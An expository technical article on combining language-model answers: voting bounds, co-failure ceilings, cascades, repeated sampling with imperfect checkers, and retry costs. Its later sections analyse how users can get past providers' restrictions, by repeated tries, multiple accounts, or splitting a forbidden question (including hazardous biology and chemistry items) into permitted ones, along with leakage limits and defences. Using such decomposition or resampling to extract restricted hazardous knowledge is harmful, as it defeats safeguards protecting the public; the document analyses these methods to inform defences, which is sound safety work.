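If a problem has a definite answer, the user can ignore the reasoning and count only the final answers. If ten requests produce ten different solutions to an equation and seven end in x = 4, a vote returns 4. In *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the models put their final answers in a marked box so that a program can find and count them. Someone also has to decide which answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but harder for sentences.

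For a question about an uncertain event, each model can give a probability, and the user can average them. Essays and research plans have no final answer to count or probability to average, so the user has to choose one of the drafts or ask a model to write a new text from all of them.

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own, which researchers call debate. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debate with a plain vote among independent answers, using five openly available models and four reasoning tasks. Each model had a fixed text limit that covered both reading and reasoning, so reading other models' answers left less room for its own reasoning. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched comparisons. Its advantage was largest under small limits and nearly disappeared under large ones.

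### When the most frequent answer wins

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p₁ and each wrong answer j with probability pⱼ. The user collects N independent answers and keeps the most common one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the right answer is more likely than every wrong one, the vote succeeds with probability at least

1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pⱼ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. If some wrong answer j is more likely than the right one, the vote succeeds with probability at most

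exp(−N(√pⱼ − √p₁)²).

As N grows, the first expression approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so adding votes makes success nearly certain on some questions and failure nearly certain on others.

The square roots come from a standard argument. Take one wrong answer j and keep a running score that starts at 1. Multiply the score by t whenever j gets a vote, and divide it by t whenever the right answer does. On average, each vote multiplies the score by

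1 − p₁ − pⱼ + p₁/t + pⱼt.

This is smallest at t = √(p₁/pⱼ), where it equals 1 − (√p₁ − √pⱼ)². If the wrong answer ties or leads, the score is at least 1, and the probability of that is at most the score's average value. After N votes, that average is at most exp(−N(√p₁ − √pⱼ)²). Adding these limits for all the wrong answers gives the bound.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With 100 answers, each wrong answer contributes about 0.032 to the sum, so the vote has at least a 90% chance of being right. Now suppose the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with the rest spread over many rare answers. The table shows both bounds.

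| Answers collected | Right answer leads, 40% to 20%: vote is right at least | Wrong answer leads, 35% to 30%: vote is right at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.1% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| 200 | 99.7% | 68.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 14.6% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 2.1% |

The true probabilities are more extreme than the bounds. In the first case, a vote among 100 answers is right about 99% of the time. In the second, it is right about 27% of the time, slightly less often than a single answer, and a vote among 1,000 is right about 2.5% of the time. The user can't tell the two cases apart by counting votes, because in both, one answer settles into a steady lead, with 40% of the votes in the first case and 35% in the second.

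*Think More or Read More?* gives a simple threshold for success. Let w be the share of a model's wrong answers that fall on its most common wrong answer. The right answer leads if its probability exceeds

w / (1 + w).

Voting can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong, if its errors are spread across different answers. On a yes/no question all errors are the same, so w = 1 and the model has to be right more than half the time. In the first example w is one third, which lowers the threshold to 25%. In the second, w is one half and the threshold is 33.3%, just above the model's 30% accuracy.

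As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of voting over a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. A user with some ability to recognise good answers can raise that share, and a user who could check answers reliably would not need the vote. Nguyen and colleagues analyse a vote in which a second model scores every answer and the answer with the highest total score wins. With enough votes, the winner is the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. In the second example, average scores of 0.6 for the right answer and 0.5 for the leading wrong one would be enough for the right answer to win, because 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175.

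### Questions that every model gets wrong

A user can also collect votes from different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong the co-failure rate, β. Any method that picks one of the models' answers will get these questions wrong too, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to voting, to routers, which select a model for each question, and to cascades, which try a cheap model first and then a stronger one if the first answer seems unreliable.

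Chen measured the rate for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download. In the main test, all 67 models answered the same 330 problems from a standard set of competition mathematics problems. Smaller groups of models wrote programs for coding contests and answered graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Questions | Every model wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
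|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

The rates are based on few cases. All the models failed on the same 17 mathematics problems and the same 5 programming problems. The mathematics count is consistent with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The multiple-choice result is weak evidence of what the models know. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would miss less than once in a million times. Chen therefore put the same science questions to 18 models without the options. On 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%), every model failed. A panel of five language models judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. The failure rate falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1%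 if all five must approve. A user holding a vote among written answers faces the same difficulty in deciding which ones match.

The correlation between pairs of models, from which the earlier formula calculates how many independent answers a group is worth, doesn't determine the ceiling. Chen proves this with an example of three models. Each is wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so every pair is uncorrelated. This leaves at least two possibilities:

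- Exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions, and none is wrong on the rest. Some model is always right, but on yes/no questions a majority vote is right only 25% of the time.
- Exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions, and all three are wrong on the rest. A majority vote is right 75% of the time, which is also the ceiling.

Pairwise correlations made combining the language models look more reliable than it was. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. The prediction was accurate for two language models and became steadily worse as Chen added more.

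Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model. If a share h of questions does so, and m models err independently with probability a on the others, the co-failure rate is

h + (1 − h)aᵐ.

Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions (h = 5%) and each fails independently on 30% of the rest (a = 30%). Two models then both fail on about 14% of questions, and five models all fail on 5.2%. Adding more models can't bring this rate below 5%.

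The ceiling applies only when the final answer is picked from the models' answers. In a mixture of agents, one model reads the answers of several others and produces the final answer. If it writes a new answer, perhaps by joining the sound first half of one proof to the sound second half of another, it may solve a problem that every model in the pool got wrong. Averaging numerical estimates also produces a new answer, so the ceiling doesn't apply there either.

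### How close voting and routing come to the ceiling

On the mathematics test, the ceiling is 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's score, so some other model was right on more than two thirds of the problems that the best model got wrong, but it is much harder to pick out the right answer from among 67.

Chen tested four routers with 15 models on a mix of easier questions. The best model alone scored 92.3%, and routing could have raised that to at most 96.7%. The most successful router achieved 9% of the possible gain, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Two did worse than using the best model for every question. The fourth, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time. Chen did not train routers for the full set of 67 models.

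Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's simple majority vote with the answers of its best member. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder exam, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

Voting helped when the models were about equally good. For the harder exam, Chen compared three answers from the single best model with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for answers from the best model and 0.42 for answers from different models. By the earlier formula, three answers from the best model are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three from different models are worth about 1.6. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was ahead in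 all 60 data splits Chen tried. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, its lead fell to 2 points, which was too small to be conclusive.

### Pooling forecasts from weaker models

The most direct test of whether weak models can replace a stronger one comes from forecasting. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts that 70 models had made about real events, such as political decisions and price movements. They arranged the models in 16 overlapping groups, and all the models in a group had answered the same set of more than a thousand questions. In each group, they tested whether two less accurate models together could match the most accurate one.

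They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better. Averaging improves this score whenever forecasters disagree. For two forecasts a and b, the score of their average equals the average of their scores minus

(a − b)² / 4.

If the event happens, forecasts of 90% and 50% have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The midpoint of the two forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, which is better than that average but worse than the 90% forecast's. So even when two models disagree, averaging their forecasts may not match the stronger model, let alone a third model that is stronger than both.

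Peng and colleagues used half of each group's questions to learn a weight for each model in a pair, then tested the weighted sum on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of its score. With plain averages, pairs matched or beat the strongest model in 8 groups. Larger pools hardly helped. Pools of three models succeeded in 12 groups, and pools of four or five succeeded in 11.

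The result is much weaker for a user who wants to save money. When Peng and colleagues required the pair's combined price to be lower than the strongest model's, only 2 of the 16 groups still had a successful pair. They compared list prices for input text, since a forecast needs very little output. The number dropped partly because the best forecaster in a group was often already cheap. In three groups it was Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download.

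The clearest success combined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Mistral Large. Together they cost $5 per million tokens, while Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in that group, cost $15. The pair's Brier score was 0.152, about 15% lower than Claude 3 Opus's 0.180.

Part of this gain may come from correcting the models' tendency to overestimate rather than from combining them. The learned weights were 0.45 and 0.23, which add up to 0.68, so if both models forecast 60%, the pair's forecast is only 41%. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues corrected weaker models one at a time, using the same past questions. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore helps in most groups, though less than the headline result suggests.

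The successful pairs were also chosen after the test results were known. Of all 1,121 pairs of weaker models, 28% matched the strongest model, so a user who picked a pair at random would usually fail. The five groups without a successful pair include all three in which a version of Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro was strongest, while the Claude 3 Opus example involves models from 2024. Sixteen overlapping groups are too few to show that newer models are harder to replace.

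### Sampling a cheaper tier

Substituting a weaker model protects against voting better than adding noise does, just as it protects better against averaging. If the weaker model's most common answer is wrong where the stronger model would have been right, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer and makes that answer look more certain.

Cheap answers can still help a user decide when to pay for an expensive one. Chen tested a cascade that took five answers from GPT-5-nano and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if they disagreed too much. The small model was right 74.8% of the time with five answers, and the large one 92.1%. To reach 85% accuracy, a user choosing questions at random would have to send 59% of them to the large model. If the user knew exactly which of the small model's answers were wrong, and the large model did as well on those questions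 as on the rest, 11% would be enough. Disagreement identifies wrong answers less reliably, but the cascade was still 11.4 percentage points more accurate than random choice at the same cost. A seller who expects customers to use the expensive tier for everything may therefore earn less than planned, even if no combination of cheap answers matches an expensive one.

A provider that withholds answers for safety reasons can use Chen's ceiling as a test. It would give a sample of restricted questions to the models that the public may use and count how often all of them fail. If every model fails on all of 100 sampled questions, the provider can be 95% confident that no vote or router among them would be right on more than 3% of similar questions. This result holds only for the number of tries tested. Each repeated request gives a user another chance at a right answer, so the provider has to test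 at least as many answers per question as a user could collect.

### Buying from several sellers

The test also has to include other companies' models, because models from different developers often differ most in their mistakes. A company's consistent price list doesn't cover those models either. Anthropic could not have ruled out the pair in Peng and colleagues' example by adjusting its own prices consistently, because one of the two models came from Mistral. It would have had to either add $10 to the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bringing the pair's price up to $15, or cut the price of Claude 3 Opus to $5 or less, which Mistral could then have undercut again.

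Buying answers from many cheap models can cost less than buying them from one expensive model. In Chen's price list from June 2026, GPT-5.5 costs $30 per million tokens of output. Chen classes 35 models from 15 developers as cheap, and buying a million tokens from all 35 would cost about $17 in total. The quality of their combined answers depends on the task, and the results for voting among models of unequal ability suggest that a simple majority vote would often give disappointing answers.

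Limits on queries have the same gap. A provider can count the requests that reach its own service, but it doesn't see what the same person asks elsewhere, and no provider counts requests to models that users run on their own machines. Peng and colleagues found ten groups in which the strongest forecaster was available only through its developer but users could download at least two of the weaker models. In three of the ten, a pair of these downloadable models matched or beat the strongest model. One such pair, Mistral Large and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series, had a Brier score almost 10% lower than Claude 3 Opus's.

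## Repeated tries at tasks whose answers can be checked

A vote among degraded answers fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, as in the earlier example of a model that is right 30% of the time. But a user who can recognise the right answer can keep asking until it appears. With this model, ten tries are enough 97% of the time.

A task is checkable if its right answer is easy to recognise. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check. The program Lean checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. Programmers write unit tests, which run code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

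### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an access tier solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the tries have different success rates, the user multiplies their failure probabilities to get the chance that all of them fail. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which a try with success probability p contributes −ln(1 − p). These contributions add up across tries just as precision adds up across noisy answers. For buyers who order all their tries in advance, a price list for one checkable task is therefore arbitrage-free if the price is non-decreasing and subadditive in −ln(1 − p).

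Suppose a seller charges $1 for a try with a 5% chance of success and $100 for one with a 90% chance. A buyer can make 45 independent cheap tries for $45 and have a 90.1% chance that at least one succeeds. To remove this saving, the seller would have to lower the expensive price to $45 or raise the cheap one to about $2.22.

A buyer who checks each answer as it arrives can also stop at the first success. On average, he then makes

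(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

tries, which is 18 in this example, so he spends about $18. Against such a buyer, the price may rise no faster than the success rate itself. The expensive try succeeds 18 times as often, so it can cost at most $18.

As with noisy answers, pricing alone can't stop a buyer who is willing to pay. If the cheap tier succeeded only once in a thousand tries, a buyer would need 2,302 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, at a cost of up to $2,302.

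### Why an average success rate misleads

These formulas use the success rate on one particular task, but a provider often knows only an average over many. Suppose the $1 tier succeeds 10% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, yet 45 tries per task solve only

½ × (1 − 0.9⁴⁵) = 49.6%

of the tasks, and no number of tries can solve more than half.

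A seller who relied on the average would charge the wrong price for both kinds of task. A buyer needs only 22 tries to reach a 90% chance of success on a solvable task, so the cheap tier would still undercut a price of $45. The seller could charge far more for tasks the cheap tier can't solve, because it offers no competition there. The buyer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of task he has. After 22 failures he can be about 91% sure that the cheap tier can't solve it, and switch to the expensive tier.

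A provider that restricts a capability for safety reasons would have to measure the success rate on each restricted task, because the average can be low even if the weak model often succeeds on a few tasks. Rare successes are also hard to rule out. Even after 100 failures in a row, a success rate of 3% remains plausible, and at that rate 76 tries have a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

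*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated tries when success rates vary continuously across tasks. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after n tries is 1/(n + 1). Solving 90% of the tasks then takes 9 tries per task, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999. If every task had a success rate of 50%, the same targets would take only 4, 7 and 10 tries. The paper confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the chance of failure falls exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems falls much more slowly because a few very hard ones remain unsolved for a long time.

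They also suggest estimating the distribution of success rates from a limited number of tries, then calculating what more tries would achieve. On artificial data, this method predicted the rate of improvement with about a tenth of the error of extending the observed curve. A provider could use it to estimate what a persistent user might achieve without making every try itself.

### What repeated tries achieve in practice

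The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It gave language models up to 10,000 tries at mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 tries at SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in published software. A fault counted as repaired if the software's unit tests passed. The table compares the cost of trying every fault once using each of two leading models of the time, and five times using a cheaper one.

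| Model | Tries per fault | Faults repaired | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The cheaper model repaired more faults for less than a third of the price. It repaired 15.9% of faults with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try system then available repaired 43%. At the same price per try, 250 tries at every fault would cost about $540. The comparison assumes that a customer has tests as good as the benchmark's, which someone reporting a new fault may not have.

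The results also confirm that an average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated tries. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of being repaired on each try, five tries would have repaired 58% of them instead of 29.6%. Repeated tries did not help models that lacked the ability altogether. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000, but eight models from the Pythia family solved none even with 10,000.

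For a fixed amount of computation, whether many tries with a small model work better than fewer tries with a large one depends on the task. On three sets of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues solved more with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 than with the 70-billion-parameter version, which allowed fewer tries. On the programming contests, the larger model was almost always better.

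In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed these and other published samples. On one set of 128 mathematics problems, the smaller Llama model had an average success rate of 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates for individual problems imply only 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Gemma-7B had trouble with the same problems (the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80), so adding it as a second cheap model would help less than adding one that failed on different problems.

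A user with many tasks can avoid wasting money on the hardest ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares two ways of spending a fixed number of tries on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems with a perfect checker. With as many tries as problems, retrying each problem until the model solved it completed 33.6% of them, while moving on after a failure and returning later completed 81.3%. With three times as many tries, the figures were 98.3% and 99.0%. A buyer who wants solutions to any of the problems therefore pays much less per solution than one who needs a particular problem solved.

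### Checkers that make mistakes

Most practical checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a user can keep trying until he succeeds only if the checker never does this. Checkers can also give inconsistent results or reject correct answers. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had unit tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In the contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions the dataset listed as correct.

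Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. Each try produces an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar's formula for the chance that the user ends up with a right answer after at most n tries is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

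The user's chance of ending up with a right answer is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts any answer. Repeated tries bring the second factor close to 1 but don't change the share of accepted answers that are right, so the user's chance of success can't exceed that share. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as the model's success rate falls, so an unreliable checker harms users of weak models most.

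*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for language models used as checkers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers and wrongly rejected 16.2%. In a test with artificially corrupted solutions, a specialised checker wrongly accepted 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of right answers. The table applies the formula to these two checkers and to three invented ones, treating wrongful acceptances as a share of all wrong answers and wrongful rejections as a share of all right answers.

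| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | 5% tier after 45 tries | Ceiling for the 5% tier | Ceiling for a 90% tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 0% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| 2.0% | 39.2% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 99.6% |
| 33.6% | 16.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 95.7% |

If the checker accepts even 1% of wrong answers, repeated tries on the $1 tier can never match the reliability of the $100 tier. A buyer who needs 90% reliability would then still have to pay the seller's original price, although many buyers would settle for 79% at less than half the price. Rejecting right answers matters less, because if the checker makes only that mistake, the user needs more tries but can still reach any level of reliability.

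Checking an answer with several judges may not help, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language models accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Suppose 40% of wrong answers each have an 80% chance of passing any given judge, the other 60% never pass, and right answers pass 90% of the time. One judge then accepts 32% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, while a majority vote of many judges accepts 40% of wrong answers and 100% of right ones. If a model is right half the time, the larger panel lowers the ceiling on its accuracy, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, from 73.8% to 71.4%. Iyengar proves that the ceiling falls whenever additional judges increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics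 problems but not on a set of science questions.

Most of the benefit of repeated tries disappears without a checker. For the smaller Llama model, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 tries to 98.4% after 10,000. Over the same range, Brown and colleagues' best method of choosing an answer by voting or by a model's scores improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Repeated tries are therefore a greater risk for a provider in programming and formal mathematics than in fields where checking an answer requires an expert or a long experiment.

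### A million steps without an error

Repeating a whole task doesn't work if it has too many steps. A model that makes an error in one of every thousand steps would complete a million steps without a mistake less than once in 10⁴⁰⁰ tries, so even a perfect check of the final result wouldn't help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) repeated each step instead.

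Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, they sent the model a separate request with the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.

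The system collected replies until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded replies that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens, since these often came from muddled reasoning. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of two votes would give only about 35%. The system completed the puzzle perfectly.

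With at least three votes per step, the task took more than three million replies. Few steps needed more than three rounds of voting, so nearly all the cost came from the first three. In theory, the required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a task with s steps grows roughly as s × ln s. Asking the model for many steps at once would raise the cost exponentially, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Reasoning models with still higher prices per token would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they never made a mistake and needed only one reply per step.

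The result depends on the model rarely getting the same step wrong twice. In two test runs on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting. A long task fails if the model usually makes the same mistake on even one step.

The experiment favours cheap models in other ways too. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They also knew the right move at every point, so they could measure the error rate before the full run. An ordinary computer program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested the ability to carry out a plan, not the insight needed to find one. They report promising early results from a system that divides long multiplications into steps by itself, but leave open whether important problems can be divided this finely. A weaker tier can therefore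 replace a stronger one where a reliable method already exists, but the experiment does not show that the weaker tier can devise the method. People who divide a restricted question into permitted ones face a related difficulty.

### What retries cost the provider

Providers also use weaker models to save computing capacity when demand is high. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, argues that this can backfire, because dissatisfied users ask again. If an answer fails its user with probability d, and a disappointed user retries with probability r, the average number of attempts per task is

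1 / (1 − dr).

In Sanabria's example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and draws 4 kilowatts, while a weaker version takes 60 milliseconds and draws 2 kilowatts. The strong model always satisfies its users, but the weaker one fails 60% of the time. Users retry after 80% of failures, so each task takes the weaker model 1.92 attempts on average. Users eventually get a satisfactory answer to 76.9% of their tasks and give up on the rest. The last row of the table divides the totals by that share.

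| | Server time, strong model | Server time, weak model | Energy, strong model | Energy, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 100 ms | 60 ms | 400 J | 120 J |
| Per task started | 100 ms | 115 ms | 400 J | 231 J |
| Per task completed | 100 ms | 150 ms | 400 J | 300 J |

The weaker model uses 40% less server time per answer but 50% more per completed task. It still saves energy, but when demand is high the provider is short of servers rather than electricity.

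Sanabria then considers a data centre that can complete 30,000 answers a second with the strong model but faces 33,300 requests a second, so its backlog grows by 3,300 a second. Switching everyone to the weaker model raises output to 50,000 answers a second, but 24,000 of those answers lead to retries, so the backlog grows by 7,300 a second. The provider can avoid this by moving only users with simple tasks to the weaker model before demand surges, since they seldom need to retry.

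Sanabria modelled all of this and did not observe any users. The numbers in the example are invented. A larger exercise covers the model ranges of five AI companies. Its speeds, quality scores and costs come from public sources, but its retry rates and the value of each lost customer are assumptions, and it tests policies only in simulation. Of 72 combinations of model and type of user, 14 saved energy while using more server time.

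The model also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing, which the studies of repeated sampling contradict. In the extreme case, the weak model would always fail on 60% of tasks and always succeed on the rest. Users would then average 3.4 attempts per task instead of 1.92, and each task started would take an average of 204 milliseconds of server time. Sanabria's example may therefore understate how much server time retries use.

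Honest retries also make it harder to limit repeated tries. A limit of ten attempts per task would hold a user of a 5% tier to a 40% chance of success. With Sanabria's numbers, only about one honest user in 1,500 would want an eleventh attempt, but about one in sixteen would if the weak model always failed on the same 60% of tasks. The provider would also have to recognise the same task when a user rewords it or submits it from another account.

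## Restricted questions split into permitted ones

A user gains nothing by repeating a question that a model always refuses, but may be able to work out the answer from the model's answers to other questions.

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant is not allowed to reveal which of eight companies a client plans to buy, but will say whether the company is publicly traded, whether it is headquartered in Europe and whether it has more than a thousand employees. If each answer rules out half of the remaining companies, three answers identify the target. A filter that checks each question separately has no basis for blocking any of them, because any one answer alone leaves four companies.

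In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model to refuse more reliably doesn't stop users from splitting a restricted question into permitted ones, because they never need a reply that breaks the rules. They tested 99 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, all classed as unsafe by a safety filter. Splitting the questions raised a small model's confidence in the right answers more than attempts to trick a larger model into answering outright did, and it set off the filters less often.

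### Measuring what answers reveal

Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage by how much a set of answers raises the user's confidence in a forbidden answer. If the user gave that answer probability p₀ before and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor p₁ gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the probability by nine, but the first counts as a leakage of 1.98 and the second as 0.02. Growing confidence in a permitted answer doesn't count at all.

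For the law firm's assistant, leakage builds up as follows.

| Answers received | Companies left | Confidence in the right company | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 2.08 |

Three answers together leak twelve times as much as the first alone. How much an answer leaks also depends on what the user already knows. The answer about employees leaks 0.17 to a newcomer but 0.69 to someone who has narrowed the list to two companies.

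### A limit for many questions

To control the total, Glukhov and colleagues require that no single answer leak more than an amount e, averaged over the replies the service might give. The limit has to hold for every question and for every user in a chosen class, whatever each of them believed beforehand. They prove that k answers then leak at most

k × e + D,

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another once the truth is fixed. The proof adds the answers one at a time. Each contributes at most what it would leak by itself, plus an amount for its dependence on the earlier answers, and D is the sum of those amounts.

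D is zero if the truth completely determines every answer, or if the answers vary independently around the truth. The three answers about the company meet the first condition because each is a fact about the company.

When D isn't zero, a limit on single answers may give no protection. Suppose the forbidden fact is the digit 7. One answer is a random digit, 5, and another is the last digit of 7 + 5, which is 2. Each answer alone is equally likely to be any digit, whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing. Anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second, adding 10 if the result is negative, and recover the 7. All the leakage is then in D, so examining the answers separately would never reveal it.

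A language model's answers probably don't fit together so neatly, but they do depend on one another, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. This dependence raises D even when a repeated mistake gives the user no new information, so the limit can be much higher than the actual leakage. A provider would need to estimate D to use the theorem, and Glukhov and colleagues do not estimate it for a real model.

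### Replacing answers with blanks

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If blanks leak nothing, this reduces the average leakage to a fraction t of what it was. The provider therefore sets

t = e / L,

where L is the most that any undefended answer can leak. If L is already below e, every answer can go through.

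Suppose L is 0.5, which corresponds to raising a user's confidence on a four-option question from 25% to about 59%. Suppose also that the provider accepts a total leakage of 0.1, roughly a rise from 25% to 34%, over 20 independent queries. Each query may then leak e = 0.1 / 20 = 0.005, so t = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. The defence therefore replaces 99% of the affected answers with blanks. The table shows how this share depends on the number of queries.

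| Queries covered | Leakage allowed per query | Answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

The guarantee holds only on average, and individual users can do much better or worse. Someone who asks 20 questions has an 82% chance of receiving only blanks. But any answer that gets through is complete. In the worst case it leaks the full 0.5, five times the total allowance, and a single such answer may be enough to do harm if the knowledge is dangerous.

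Repeating a question also uses up queries. At t = 0.01, a user who asks the same question 69 times has an even chance of getting a real answer. Deciding only once per question whether to give a real answer would stop this until the user reworded the question, as with fixed noise.

### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if blanks are worthless to honest users, the defence leaves those users with a fraction t of the usefulness they had before. In the example, that is a loss of 99%.

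They also prove a limit for every defence that keeps leakage below e, however cleverly it works. Suppose an honest user wants the answer to a question of his own. The amount he can learn from one reply is at most e plus two other quantities:

- the uncertainty that would remain about his question if he knew the answer to the forbidden one
- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

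The forbidden question that gives the smallest total sets the limit. The first quantity is large if the user's question is unrelated to every forbidden one, and the theorem then hardly restricts him. It is zero if his question is itself forbidden. For example, a vaccine developer and someone planning harm might both want the same fact about a virus. The developer can then learn no more than e, unless the reply points towards a harmless conclusion. With e = 0.005, that is less than 1% of the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. To serve the developer properly, the provider has to distinguish the two users by something other than their questions.

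### What the provider would have to know

As with a privacy budget, the number of queries, k, has to include queries from every account whose answers might reach the same person. If the provider sets t for 20 queries per account, someone with ten accounts can make 200, which raises the limit on total leakage from 0.1 to 1.

The provider also has to specify the forbidden answers in advance. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, where the forbidden answer is one of the options. For an open-ended request, the provider must describe every text that would give the knowledge away, and the theorem doesn't protect against dangers missing from the list. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes a similar point about software that monitors for misuse. Any set of safety rules is incomplete because nobody can know every harmful aim beforehand.

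It is also unclear which questions the defence should cover. If it covers every question, 99% of recipe requests will also get blank answers. If it covers only questions related to forbidden ones, a user who gets a blank can infer that his question is related, which contradicts the assumption that blanks leak nothing.

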